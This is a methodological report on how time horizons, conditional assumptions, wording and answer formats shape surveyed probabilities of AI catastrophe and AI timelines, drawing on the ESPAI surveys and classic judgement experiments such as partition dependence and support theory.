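# How time horizon and conditional framing change stated probabilities of AI catastrophe

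## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe means

AI researchers, forecasters and public figures often estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe. Their estimates range from almost 0% to almost 100%. Much of this spread comes from disagreement about AI, but the estimates also depend on the question. People give different answers about 2030 than about 2100, and their answers change again when they are asked to assume that advanced AI has already arrived. The same person can honestly answer 1% to one such question and 10% to another without changing their beliefs.

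People use the terms for AI risk loosely. In this report, a catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, and extinction is the end of humanity. Existential catastrophe is broader and includes any permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can replace human labour, although each study has its own definition. "P(doom)" is popular shorthand for almost any probability of an AI disaster. The term began on the web forum LessWrong around 2009 and became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4.

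Much of the data comes from a few projects. The research group AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, surveying researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in earlier, mostly short-range, tournaments. The XPT defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10% of humans within five years. The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters about the course of AI, so it can track how their forecasts change.

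### Event, horizon and condition

A stated probability is incomplete without an event, a horizon (the date by which, or period within which, the event must happen to count) and a condition (whatever the speaker is taking for granted). "There is a 5% chance of doom" lacks all three. A complete version, specific enough for someone else to disagree with, would be "There is a 5% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, whether or not anyone builds AGI."

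In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), Isaac King listed some of the things people mean by the term: that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that we die shortly after AGI arrives, or that we die shortly after superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives. King thought there were about ten more. Each version depends on a different dispute. Someone who doubts that language models can become AGI has a reason to give a low number over ten years, but that doubt has no bearing on how hard a superintelligence would be to align with human aims. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay described people who expect current language models to fall short of AGI but expect real AGI to be hard to align. They may, without contradiction, give a low probability of doom before 2030 and a high one before 2100.

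The event is the part of a stated probability that people most often assume they agree on. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, human extinction or permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose control of their future. A commenter on King's essay invented a conversation to illustrate the confusion. Alice says 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob says 5%, meaning extinction, though he privately thinks disempowerment is 95% likely. They leave believing that they disagree by a factor of eighteen, although their estimates for disempowerment are only five percentage points apart.

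Careful surveys have this problem too. ESPAI's main risk questions are about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that nobody knows how much of the resulting probability is for literal extinction. She suspects from respondents' written remarks that the share may be low. LEAP asked its panellists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the state of AI most resembled a "rapid" progress scenario, and the average expert's answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post, the institute first reported this as the probability of the rapid scenario and later restored the question's wording. A forecaster could expect 23% of the panel to pick the rapid scenario and still be nearly sure that most would pick a slower one.

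A time horizon can be a calendar date or a length of time from today, or it can be unlimited. At the end of 2026, "the next hundred years" extends about 26 years beyond "this century". When someone repeats a survey in a later year, a hundred-year horizon ends later, while "by 2100" covers a shorter period.

The condition is the easiest part of a stated probability to leave out. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* recommends separating at least two probabilities of doom, one "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques" and one all things considered. The gap between them reflects a judgement about how competently humanity will behave. One commenter objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the conditional number may greatly overstate the risk, and that readers would quote it as a forecast anyway.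 The commenter seems right about readers, but that is less of an argument against asking for the number if the condition is reported with it.

The effect of a small change in a question's conditions can be hard to establish afterwards. The organisers of a public event at Harvard University borrowed ESPAI's extinction question for their audience and added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, which reads as an assumption that nobody slows AI down. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers who answered ESPAI. The added word may have contributed to the difference, but the design cannot separate its effect from those of other differences between the surveys. The audience was self-selected, came from a different population, chose from bands instead of giving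 free numbers, and answered after two more years of AI progress.

Research papers can also state probabilities without a date or a condition. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) does this when it opens by contrasting one scientist's estimate of 99% with another's of effectively zero.

### Cumulative probability, hazard rate and arrival curve

Most published figures are cumulative probabilities: the probability that an event has happened by a given date. The hazard rate is the probability that the event happens in a given year, provided that it has not happened before. The two are linked through survival. To reach the end of year T without a catastrophe, the world has to get through every year up to T, so

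S(T) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

where h₁ is the hazard in the first year, h₂ the hazard in the second, and so on. The cumulative probability of catastrophe is what remains, C(T) = 1 − S(T). A steady hazard of 0.1% a year adds up to about 7.2% over 75 years. At 1% a year the total is about 53%, and not 75%, because the later years count only in worlds that have survived the earlier ones.

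A steady hazard is an unnatural assumption for AI, since most of the feared events need a kind of AI that may not exist yet. An arrival curve accounts for this by giving, for each year, the cumulative probability that a defined level of AI has been reached. The best-known example comes from ESPAI, which uses high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. In the 2023 survey, the average curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

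Even this curve is conditional, because respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A large war or a pandemic that halts research would count as such a disruption, and so would an early AI catastrophe. If such disruptions would delay HLMI, multiplying the curve by a risk figure will somewhat overstate the unconditional probability.

### What coherent answers have in common

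There is no track record of past AI catastrophes to check a stated probability against, but readers can still check whether one person's answers are consistent with each other. Three rules cover most of these checks.

A longer time horizon never lowers the probability of catastrophe, because any catastrophe that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100. Even if the hazard rate later falls to zero, the cumulative probability levels off rather than declining.

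The averaging rule connects conditional and unconditional probabilities. For one event and one horizon,

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(catastrophe if no AGI)

The unconditional probability of catastrophe is a weighted average of the probability if AGI is developed and the probability if it isn't, so it lies between the two. If AGI makes catastrophe more likely, the probability assuming AGI is higher than the unconditional one, and the difference is largest for people who doubt that AGI is coming.

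Under the part–whole rule, an event cannot be more probable than a broader event that includes it. For example, extinction caused by AI cannot be more probable than extinction from any cause, and extinction alone cannot be more probable than "extinction or permanent disempowerment".

AI Impacts applies two of these rules to its own survey, ESPAI. The survey has three versions of the extinction question, each given to a different random part of the sample. One has no time limit, one covers only the next 100 years, and one covers only catastrophes that follow from a human failure to control AI. If the typical answer to every version is at least 5%, then the typical respondent must put the risk from all AI advances, over all time, at 5% or more. The hundred-year answer is a minimum for that risk under the horizon rule, and the loss-of-control answer is a minimum under the part–whole rule.

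Coherent answers can differ widely. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. She thinks its arrival would carry a 10% chance of immediate catastrophe and that AI poses no other risk of catastrophe.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030? | 10% × 10% | 1% |
| Catastrophe by 2050? | 50% × 10% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100? | 80% × 10% | 8% |
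| Catastrophe, if AGI arrives? | 10% | 10% |

An interviewer who wants her P(doom) could report any of the four figures. They obey the horizon rule, and the 8% is the correct weighted average: 80% of 10%, plus 20% of zero. Her total risk grows with a longer horizon, but her hazard rate falls. Spread evenly within each period, the risk she sees is about 0.2% a year between 2030 and 2050 and about 0.06% a year between 2050 and 2100.

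Forecasters who disagree can also state the same probability. Suppose a second forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive by 2050 and gives it a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe. Asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050, both forecasters say 5%. The first thinks AGI is half as likely to arrive by then but twice as likely to end in catastrophe, so the two differences cancel.

### Four conditions that sound alike

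For simplicity, the example assumes that AGI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Few people who think about the subject believe that. An early arrival would mean fast progress and little time to prepare, so assuming that AGI arrives in 2030 also means assuming a good deal about the world at that time. When the danger depends on the date, phrases that look interchangeable refer to different probabilities.

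In this example, the forecaster keeps her arrival curve and adds two points to it, a 65% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and a 90% chance that it ever arrives. She now thinks AGI brings a 20% risk of catastrophe if it arrives by 2030, 10% if it arrives between 2031 and 2050, and 5% if it arrives later. She also thinks only half of the catastrophes would come in the first ten years after arrival, and the rest later.

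Her probability of catastrophe is 20% if AGI arrives in 2030. The condition "if AGI arrives by 2070" covers every arrival date up to 2070, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Early arrivals contribute 2 percentage points of risk, middle ones 4 and late ones 0.75, for a total of 6.75. She gives AGI a 65% chance of arriving by 2070, so her probability of catastrophe under this condition is 6.75/65, or about 10.4%. It drops to about 8.9% under "if AGI ever arrives", which also includes arrivals after 2070, when she thinks people will be better prepared.

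A probability of catastrophe "within ten years of AGI" also assumes that AGI arrives, but it counts only catastrophes in the ten years after that. On her beliefs, it is about 4.4%. How much the ten-year limit lowers the probability depends on the kind of disaster a person has in mind. Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of King's essay pointed out that in some of the older scenarios, where an AI improves itself abruptly and gains a decisive advantage, nearly all of the danger falls in the first few years, so the limit excludes little of the risk. For slower scenarios, it can exclude most of the risk.

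A condition on when AGI arrives also sets no deadline for the catastrophe, and the 10.4% estimate has none. If the question required both AGI and the catastrophe by 2070, AGI arriving in 2069 would leave only one year for anything to go wrong, so the probability would have to be lower. Questions of this type need a date for the catastrophe as well as for AGI.

### Individual and group incoherence

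The rules so far apply to one person's answers, but most published figures summarize a group's. Individual incoherence is a conflict among one person's own answers, and group incoherence is a conflict among a group's medians or means. Group incoherence can result from the arithmetic of summarizing alone, even when every member's answers follow the rules.

Take three people, all perfectly coherent, who think that catastrophe by 2100 is possible only if AGI arrives by then.

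| | AGI by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100, if AGI by then | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Ben | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Carl | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| Median | 50% | 20% | 2% |
| Mean | 48.3% | 20.3% | 4.3% |

Multiplying the medians gives an unconditional risk of 50% × 20% = 10%, but the median unconditional risk is 2%. The two figures differ even though nobody has made a mistake, because Ben gives the median answers on AGI and conditional risk, while Carl gives the median answer on unconditional risk. The averaging rule doesn't apply to a mixture of Ben's and Carl's answers.

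Means do better, but multiplying them can still give the wrong figure. The mean unconditional risk, 4.3%, equals the mean of the three people's own weighted averages, but the product of the other two means is about 9.8%. The difference is the covariance between the columns. Those who think AGI likely also think it fairly safe, so high weights fall on low risks. If they thought it more dangerous than the others did, the product would be too low. The three published means are certain to fit the averaging rule only when everyone gives AGI the same probability. Otherwise, the conditional mean has to weight each person's answer by their own probability of AGI. Calculated that way, it is 8.9%, and 48.3% × 8.9% is 4.3%. An analyst needs the individual answers for this calculation because the column averages don't contain enough information.

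The other two rules do hold for group medians and means. If every member's answer for 2100 is at least as high as their answer for 2050, then the group's median and mean for 2100 are at least as high as those for 2050. So if the same people answer both questions and their median for 2100 is lower than their median for 2050, at least one of them gave incoherent answers. The part–whole rule carries over to groups in the same way. A stronger version, that the probabilities of separate parts of a risk add up to the probability of the whole, holds for each coherent person and for group means, but not always for medians.

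Checking directly for contradictions requires the same people to answer each version of a question. In ESPAI, random subsets of respondents see different wordings, and nobody answers two versions of the extinction question. This is a good way to measure the effect of wording but a poor way to detect contradictions in one person's answers. Small reversals between subsets, such as a higher probability for a shorter time horizon, can arise by chance. A tournament or panel that asks each forecaster about several dates allows a direct check, but people who see the questions side by side can adjust their answers to make them consistent.

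## Experiments on horizon and answer format outside AI

Psychologists studied the effects of horizon, wording and answer format long before anyone surveyed AI researchers about extinction. They asked about topics including car accidents, causes of death, the weather and the fall of governments. Many of the experiments gave each wording to a different random group, as ESPAI does. Only some can show which answer was closer to the truth.

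### Seat belts and small repeated risks

In the 1970s few American motorists wore seat belts, although most knew that belts prevent injuries. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, suggested that drivers were thinking about one trip at a time. By their estimate, about one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. The average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years of driving. If every trip carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one disabling injury in a lifetime is

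1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^40,000 ≈ 33%

The same calculation gives about 1% for a fatal accident.

To test whether seeing risk over a lifetime changes people's views, the researchers recruited 79 people, mostly students, through a newspaper at the University of Oregon. A random half saw the single-trip figures and the rest saw the figures for 40,000 trips. In the lifetime group, 39% expected to wear seat belts more often, compared with 10% (4 of 41) in the single-trip group. A law requiring belts or air bags had the support of 78% of the lifetime group and 54% of the single-trip group.

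The two groups also received different advice, so the design can't separate its effect from that of the horizon. The single-trip figures came with a statement that belts were "just not necessary", and the lifetime figures with one that called them "quite important". Participants also didn't have to estimate a probability. Both sets of figures described the same risk, so the study could compare how strongly people reacted but not how accurate they were.

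Slovic and colleagues also describe, in the seat-belt paper, an earlier experiment by the same group. Participants ran an imaginary farm and chose whether to insure it against five hazards, each with the same expected loss and a $500 premium. Only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, which would have cost them the farm, but 73% insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980. Here too, the researchers could get people to insure against rare threats by having them consider a longer period.

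This suggests that people may dismiss a small yearly risk of AI catastrophe but take the same risk seriously over a century. If they round each year's risk down to zero, their yearly answers will add up to less than their answer for the whole century. This extrapolates from decisions about buying insurance, which is a different task from stating a probability.

### Scope insensitivity and the fall of Assad

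Scope insensitivity is the tendency to change a judgement too little when the size of what is being judged changes. In one example, people offered about as much money to save 2,000 migratory birds as to save 200,000. In a forecast, the scope can be the length of time it covers.

Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe a test of whether the time horizon affects forecasts in their book *Superforecasting* (2015). In early 2012, researchers asked one random group of forecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria was to fall within three months, and asked another random group the same question for six months. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman predicted that the horizon would make no difference. He expected people to do the easier task of weighing the arguments for and against the regime's fall, and to report the balance as a probability.

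He was right about the regular forecasters. In the table, the last two columns are calculations from the forecasters' answers.

| Group | Fall within 3 months | Fall within 6 months | 6-month figure if the hazard were steady | Implied chance of a fall in months 4–6, if none before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% | 1.7% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% | 10.6% |

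The hazard could have fallen over time, since a regime in crisis may be in most danger at first and safer if it survives. But the regular forecasters' answers are consistent only if the hazard fell from 40% in the first three months to less than 2% in the next three. The superforecasters' answers imply a much milder decline, from 15% to about 11%. Nobody answered both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves.

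Assad stayed in power until December 2024, so the superforecasters' lower estimates were closer to the outcome at both horizons. But one event can't show how likely his fall was in early 2012 or which horizon produced better forecasts. The case was also unusually extreme. In the other tests Barbara Mellers and her colleagues ran, regular forecasters responded to the scope of the question, but less than they should have.

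Applied to AI, scope insensitivity would make answers for 2030 and 2100 too similar. Someone who hears "by 2030" but thinks about AI in general will probably answer too high, while someone who hears "by 2100" but thinks only about the next few years will answer too low. People could overlook conditions in the same way. Someone who ignores "if AGI arrives by 2070" will give a conditional answer too close to their unconditional one.

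The superforecasters in these studies were the top 2% of participants in each year of a series of geopolitical tournaments sponsored by the research arm of the US intelligence community. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) list scope sensitivity among the skills superforecasters acquired, along with advantages such as open-mindedness, motivation and stimulating teams, in *How generalizable is good judgment?* In the paper's surveys, superforecasters matched or beat regular forecasters and undergraduates on laboratory tests of coherent reasoning, none of which involved time horizons. The regular forecasters had worked alone and without training in probability, so it's hard to say how much of the superforecasters' advantage came from talent.

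Checking only for contradictory answers would miss most scope insensitivity. *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences* describes a task in which people rate the chance that each of ten events will happen to them in the next year and in the next five years. A pair of answers counts as correct if the one-year figure is no higher than the five-year figure, so answering 40% both times is correct. A group can therefore score well while paying almost no attention to the time horizon.

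### Support theory and unpacking

Surveys can also divide a risk into parts, such as separate decades or separate kinds of disaster. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. Each description brings to mind some amount of evidence, or support, written s. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

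P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People usually give an event a higher probability when its description lists specific cases, because the list reminds them of cases they would otherwise have overlooked. Tversky and Koehler call this unpacking. For example, "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident" usually gets a higher probability than "death due to an accident", although both cover the same deaths. Describing the alternative in more detail lowers the judged probability of the event.

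Suppose a respondent gives "an AI catastrophe this century" a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe this century" a support of 9, and so states a probability of 10%. The answer can change even if the event and the horizon stay the same. If a list of possible disasters doubles the support for catastrophe, the answer rises to 2/11, or about 18%. If a list of ways to avoid disaster doubles the support for no catastrophe instead, the answer falls to 1/19, or about 5%.

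When people judge the parts separately, the total tends to be higher still. One explanation is that respondents take each item on a list as a hint from the researcher that it matters. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking participants to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Participants could not have taken the digit as a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%, so some of them must have been too high.

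By this mechanism, separate questions about each decade would give a higher total for the century than a single question would. Neglect of small risks would lower the total, and the car and insurance studies can't show which effect is larger for a rare event over a long period. A conditional question should raise the stated probability if it details how AGI could go wrong, and lower it if it details safeguards.

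Professional experience doesn't remove the effect. When 32 men with experience of planning searches considered a fictional missing person, those who first went through five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* found that intelligence analysts were also prone to unpacking effects, whether or not they used a standard technique for weighing competing hypotheses. The researchers adjusted each analyst's answers to obey the rules of probability, then combined the analysts' judgements. Together, these steps reduced the average error by 61%, but the study's figure doesn't show how much the adjustment contributed by itself.

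Support theory's prediction that the stated probabilities of an event and its opposite always add up to 100% has held up less well. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. If their finding applies to AI, subtracting people's probability of survival from 100% may not give the probability of catastrophe they would have stated. In some studies, including David Mandel's 2005 study of how people judge the risk of terrorism, the totals were nearer to 100% when people gave the two probabilities close together than when they gave them far apart.

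### Partition dependence

The wording of a question also suggests how many possibilities there are. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that people start by giving every listed possibility an equal probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Their answers therefore depend on the partition, the way the question divides up the possibilities. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities and a starting point of 1/2, while "Will the hottest day of next week be Sunday?" suggests seven, one for each day, and a starting point of 1/7.

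Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich tested questions of this kind in 2003. When the wording suggested many possibilities, 49% of participants gave exactly the equal share, compared with 19% when it suggested two. In another study, participants read part of a recommendation letter and judged a job applicant's chances. The median was 40% with the two-way wording and 23% with the many-way wording. Both samples were small (94 and 73 people). Ding and Feldman repeated the work with 603 Americans in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* and mostly confirmed it, though the effects were weaker. One of the three questions from the first study did not replicate consistently, nor did a study in which people chose between bets.

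A simplified formula shows what this could do to a question about a rare catastrophe:

stated probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × (share of the listed options that count as catastrophe)

Here w is the weight a person gives to the equal shares. Suppose w is 20%, a value chosen only for illustration, and the person believes the risk this century is 4%.

| Options in the question | Equal-share starting point | Stated probability |
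|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 50% | 13.2% |
| Catastrophe in each of four periods; no catastrophe | 80% | 19.2% |
| Catastrophe; four different safe outcomes | 20% | 7.2% |

Dividing a long horizon into more periods raises the total probability, as unpacking does. A plain yes-or-no question also inflates small probabilities more than large ones. If the same person believes the risk would be 20% once AGI arrives, the stated answer under the formula would be 26%. The person believes the conditional risk is five times the unconditional risk of 4%, but the stated answers, 26% and 13.2%, differ only by a factor of about two.

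There is some basis for preferring one wording of the weather question. Exactly one day is the hottest, barring ties, so someone who knows nothing about next week's weather can't reasonably give every day a 50% chance. Questions about AI catastrophe have no such natural set of equal possibilities, and a survey designer can't learn from partition experiments how many periods to list.

Across their five studies, Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject, but that even leading experts in decision analysis show it. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that the bias also persists when people give a range instead of a single number. In online surveys, earlier answers may also distort later ones. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) models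 an expert's answer as a mixture of real belief, the partition and the answers to earlier questions. On that model, a low answer for 2030 would lower the answer for 2100 that follows it, and a low unconditional answer would lower the conditional answer that follows it.

Conditions can mislead people who count possibilities. Fox and Levav ask how likely Ames is to be the strongest of three candidates, given that Ames is stronger than Clark. If nothing else distinguishes the candidates, the answer is 2/3, because Ames is first in two of the three rankings that put Ames above Clark. People who only cross out Clark and count the two remaining candidates get 1/2, because they miss that the condition is also evidence that Ames is strong. Similarly, people who read "if AGI arrives by 2030" only as ruling out later dates overlook the fast progress it implies. Their probability of catastrophe will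 be too low if fast progress is dangerous, or too high if it is reassuring.

### Fixed values and fixed probabilities

A researcher can draw a whole probability curve by giving people values and asking for probabilities, or by giving them probabilities and asking for values. A fixed-years question about AI uses the first method, with dates as the values. Laboratory studies comparing the two methods disagree about which is better, partly because the studies measure different things.

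Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, used a probability wheel, a disc whose coloured part represents a chance. In one method they kept the wheel fixed and looked for the value of an unknown quantity that matched it. In the other they kept the value fixed and looked for the matching probability. Fixing the value, which corresponds to asking about fixed years, had a slight but consistent advantage. It produced more accurate and more precise curves, which less often broke the rule that a cumulative probability can't fall. It was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it.

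In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) made the opposite recommendation. They had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate. In one format, participants divided 100% among five ranges of values. In the other, they gave the values they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys was 0.58 when they gave values, but only 0.26 when they divided 100% among ranges.

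Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend fixed probabilities, above all for finding good forecasters. However, a format can rank people consistently without being accurate, for example if it makes everyone's dates too late. The researchers also scored the two formats by different rules. In their simulations, the rule for fixed values gave good and bad forecasters similar scores when the outcome was unsurprising, which may explain part of the gap between the formats. Fixed probabilities also confused some participants, who gave values that went down when they should have gone up, an error that the five ranges made impossible.

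Neither result establishes that one format makes people expect events sooner. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* notes that people give later dates for AI events when the question fixes the years and asks for probabilities, but that the group hasn't seen this pattern elsewhere. Partition dependence might explain a difference in the shape of the curve. If people treat each fixed year as a yes-or-no question, it will pull low probabilities up and high ones down, which flattens the curve. Questions that fix the probabilities have a more basic limitation for catastrophes, because someone who thinks the total risk is 3% can't give a year when it will reach 10%.

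### How far the results carry over to AI

Slovic and colleagues could calculate a lifetime risk because they had official accident counts and Americans made about 163 billion car trips a year. They also assumed that each trip's risk was independent of the others. AI catastrophe has no such record, and its yearly risks are unlikely to be independent, since an unsolved safety problem can carry over from one year to the next.

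Forecasting tournaments asked about single events, but *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* reports that their questions had horizons of only a few weeks to several months. Superforecasters who can distinguish between horizons of three and six months may or may not be as good at distinguishing between 2030 and 2100. Mellers and colleagues note that expert predictions improve when people get regular, clear feedback, as weather forecasters and bridge players do. Someone who gives a probability of extinction by 2100 won't get such feedback in time to learn from it.

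The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) suggested that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. Partition dependence would have the opposite effect, raising answers to yes-or-no questions about small risks. These experiments don't measure either effect for extinction. They give good reason to expect AI forecasts to change with the wording, but they don't show how much to correct those forecasts.

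## Fixed years against fixed probabilities in surveys of AI researchers

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, from AI Impacts, reports the latest wave of ESPAI, from 2024. The 2023 wave was larger, and its public raw answers allow a close comparison of two ways to ask when AI will reach a milestone.

In 2023, AI Impacts randomly gave each participant one of two formats for all timing questions. Half got fixed-years questions, usually about how likely a milestone was within 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half got fixed-probabilities questions, about how many years it would take for the milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. For HLMI, the last of the fixed years was 40 instead of 50. This mismatch began as a mistake in an earlier wave, and Grace and colleagues kept it to keep the waves comparable.

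### The effect on high-level machine intelligence

These are the median answers about HLMI in each group:

| Format | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% after 5 years | 50% after 20 years | 90% after 50 years |
| Fixed years | 10% after 10 years | 30% after 20 years | 50% after 40 years |

The typical respondent who was given fixed probabilities and asked for years expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) after 20 years. The typical respondent who was given fixed years and asked for probabilities expected it after 40 years, twice as long. Grace and colleagues' averaged curves show the same ratio, reaching 50% after 17 years with fixed probabilities and 34 years with fixed years.

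Two groups with the same beliefs would produce the same median curve whether they were asked for years or probabilities, so comparing a median of years with a median of probabilities doesn't create the gap. If half of a group thinks HLMI is at least 50% likely within 20 years, that same half would put the 50% point at 20 years or less.

The two groups gave very different forecasts of when machines would be able to do the job of a retail salesperson, according to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). In the fixed-years group, the median probability that this would happen by 2043 was 50%. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of people gave 2043 or an earlier year as the date by which it was 50% likely.

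The 17-year gap between the two question formats for HLMI was also larger than the change in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023. That forecast moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, over a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The question format doesn't explain this change, because even the fixed-years group in 2023 expected HLMI sooner than the combined 2022 sample had.

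### The effect in other surveys

AI Impacts first saw the pattern when it tested questions for the 2016 survey on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers gave later dates in the fixed-years format, and so did the AI researchers who then took the survey. The pattern appeared again in 2022. Since the workers were not AI specialists, the effect probably doesn't depend on anything particular to how researchers think about their field.

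Comparisons between survey waves are safest within one question format. In the 2016 survey (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017), the median answers were 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the medians were 40, 70 and 100 years. Grace and colleagues also compared the 2022 and 2023 answers to fixed-probabilities questions. After they trimmed the most extreme answers, the 50% date for FAOL had moved about 38 years closer, with a confidence interval of 13 to 62 years.

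*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers that also recontacted some respondents from 2016. The 2019 researchers expected AI to reach many milestones sooner than the 2016 researchers had. However, the 2019 survey defined HLMI as machines doing almost all economically relevant tasks, while ESPAI's definition requires every task, so an earlier date for HLMI could partly reflect an easier milestone.

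Surveying the same people again can show whether they have changed their minds, but only if each person gets the same question format both times. If a researcher answers first with years and later with probabilities, the switch could make the second forecast a decade or more later and hide a real move towards earlier dates.

### Possible causes of the format effect

Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight in their combined forecast. The cause of the difference is also uncertain, but the data count against partition dependence, which would pull answers to a yes-or-no question towards 50%. If respondents thought HLMI was 50% likely within 20 years, as the fixed-probabilities median implies, that pull would leave their answer at 50%, but the fixed-years median was 30%. If the pull did affect that answer, the group's real belief was below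 30%, which makes the disagreement between the formats larger.

The fixed-probabilities questions could account for some of the effect because they presuppose that the milestone will eventually become 90% likely. A respondent who doubts this has to write something like "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years. Others may have accepted the premise and named a date they would not otherwise have believed in.

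Some respondents may also have misread the fixed-years questions, where each answer should be cumulative. A person who expects a 20% chance of HLMI in the first decade, 20% in the second and 30% over the following two decades should answer 20%, 40% and 70%. If they treat the dates as separate periods, they will answer 20%, 20% and 30%, and their forecast will look much later than it is.

Grace and colleagues found 196 participants whose probabilities fell over time on at least one question, and removed those answers. Seven of these participants had also given probabilities for the three dates that added up to exactly 100%, as if they were dividing one total among the dates. Seven people are too few to explain a 17-year gap, but anyone who misread the questions would have passed the check if their probabilities happened to rise over time.

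Researchers could learn more about accuracy by scoring both groups' forecasts for the 39 individual tasks in the 2023 survey. They would have to include tasks that AI has not yet accomplished, because scoring only the accomplished ones would favor the format with the earlier dates.

### Tasks and occupations

A change in the milestone's description has a larger effect than the answer format. Grace and colleagues' combined forecasts for HLMI, which is about tasks, and FAOL, which is about occupations, have been far apart in each of these waves:

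| Survey | HLMI, 10% | FAOL, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 50% | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it's hard to see which occupation would still need a person. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should then arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), yet the forecasts put it generations later. Different random subsets of respondents answered the two questions, so the group's forecasts are inconsistent, but this doesn't show that any individual's were.

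The HLMI question was about tasks, while the FAOL question was about occupations. In addition, only HLMI respondents were told to assume that science would continue undisrupted, so FAOL respondents may have allowed for wars, pandemics or other setbacks.

A rough calculation suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. In the fixed-years groups, the mean probability within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. Suppose the two milestones are the same event and that a major disruption would rule it out for the whole period. Then

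12.3% = P(no disruption) × 34.7%

which gives about a 35% chance of no disruption. Respondents would need to see a 65% chance that something will derail science within 20 years. If automation could still happen after a disruption, the required chance would be higher still. It could be lower if the people who expect HLMI soonest are also the ones who most expect a disruption.

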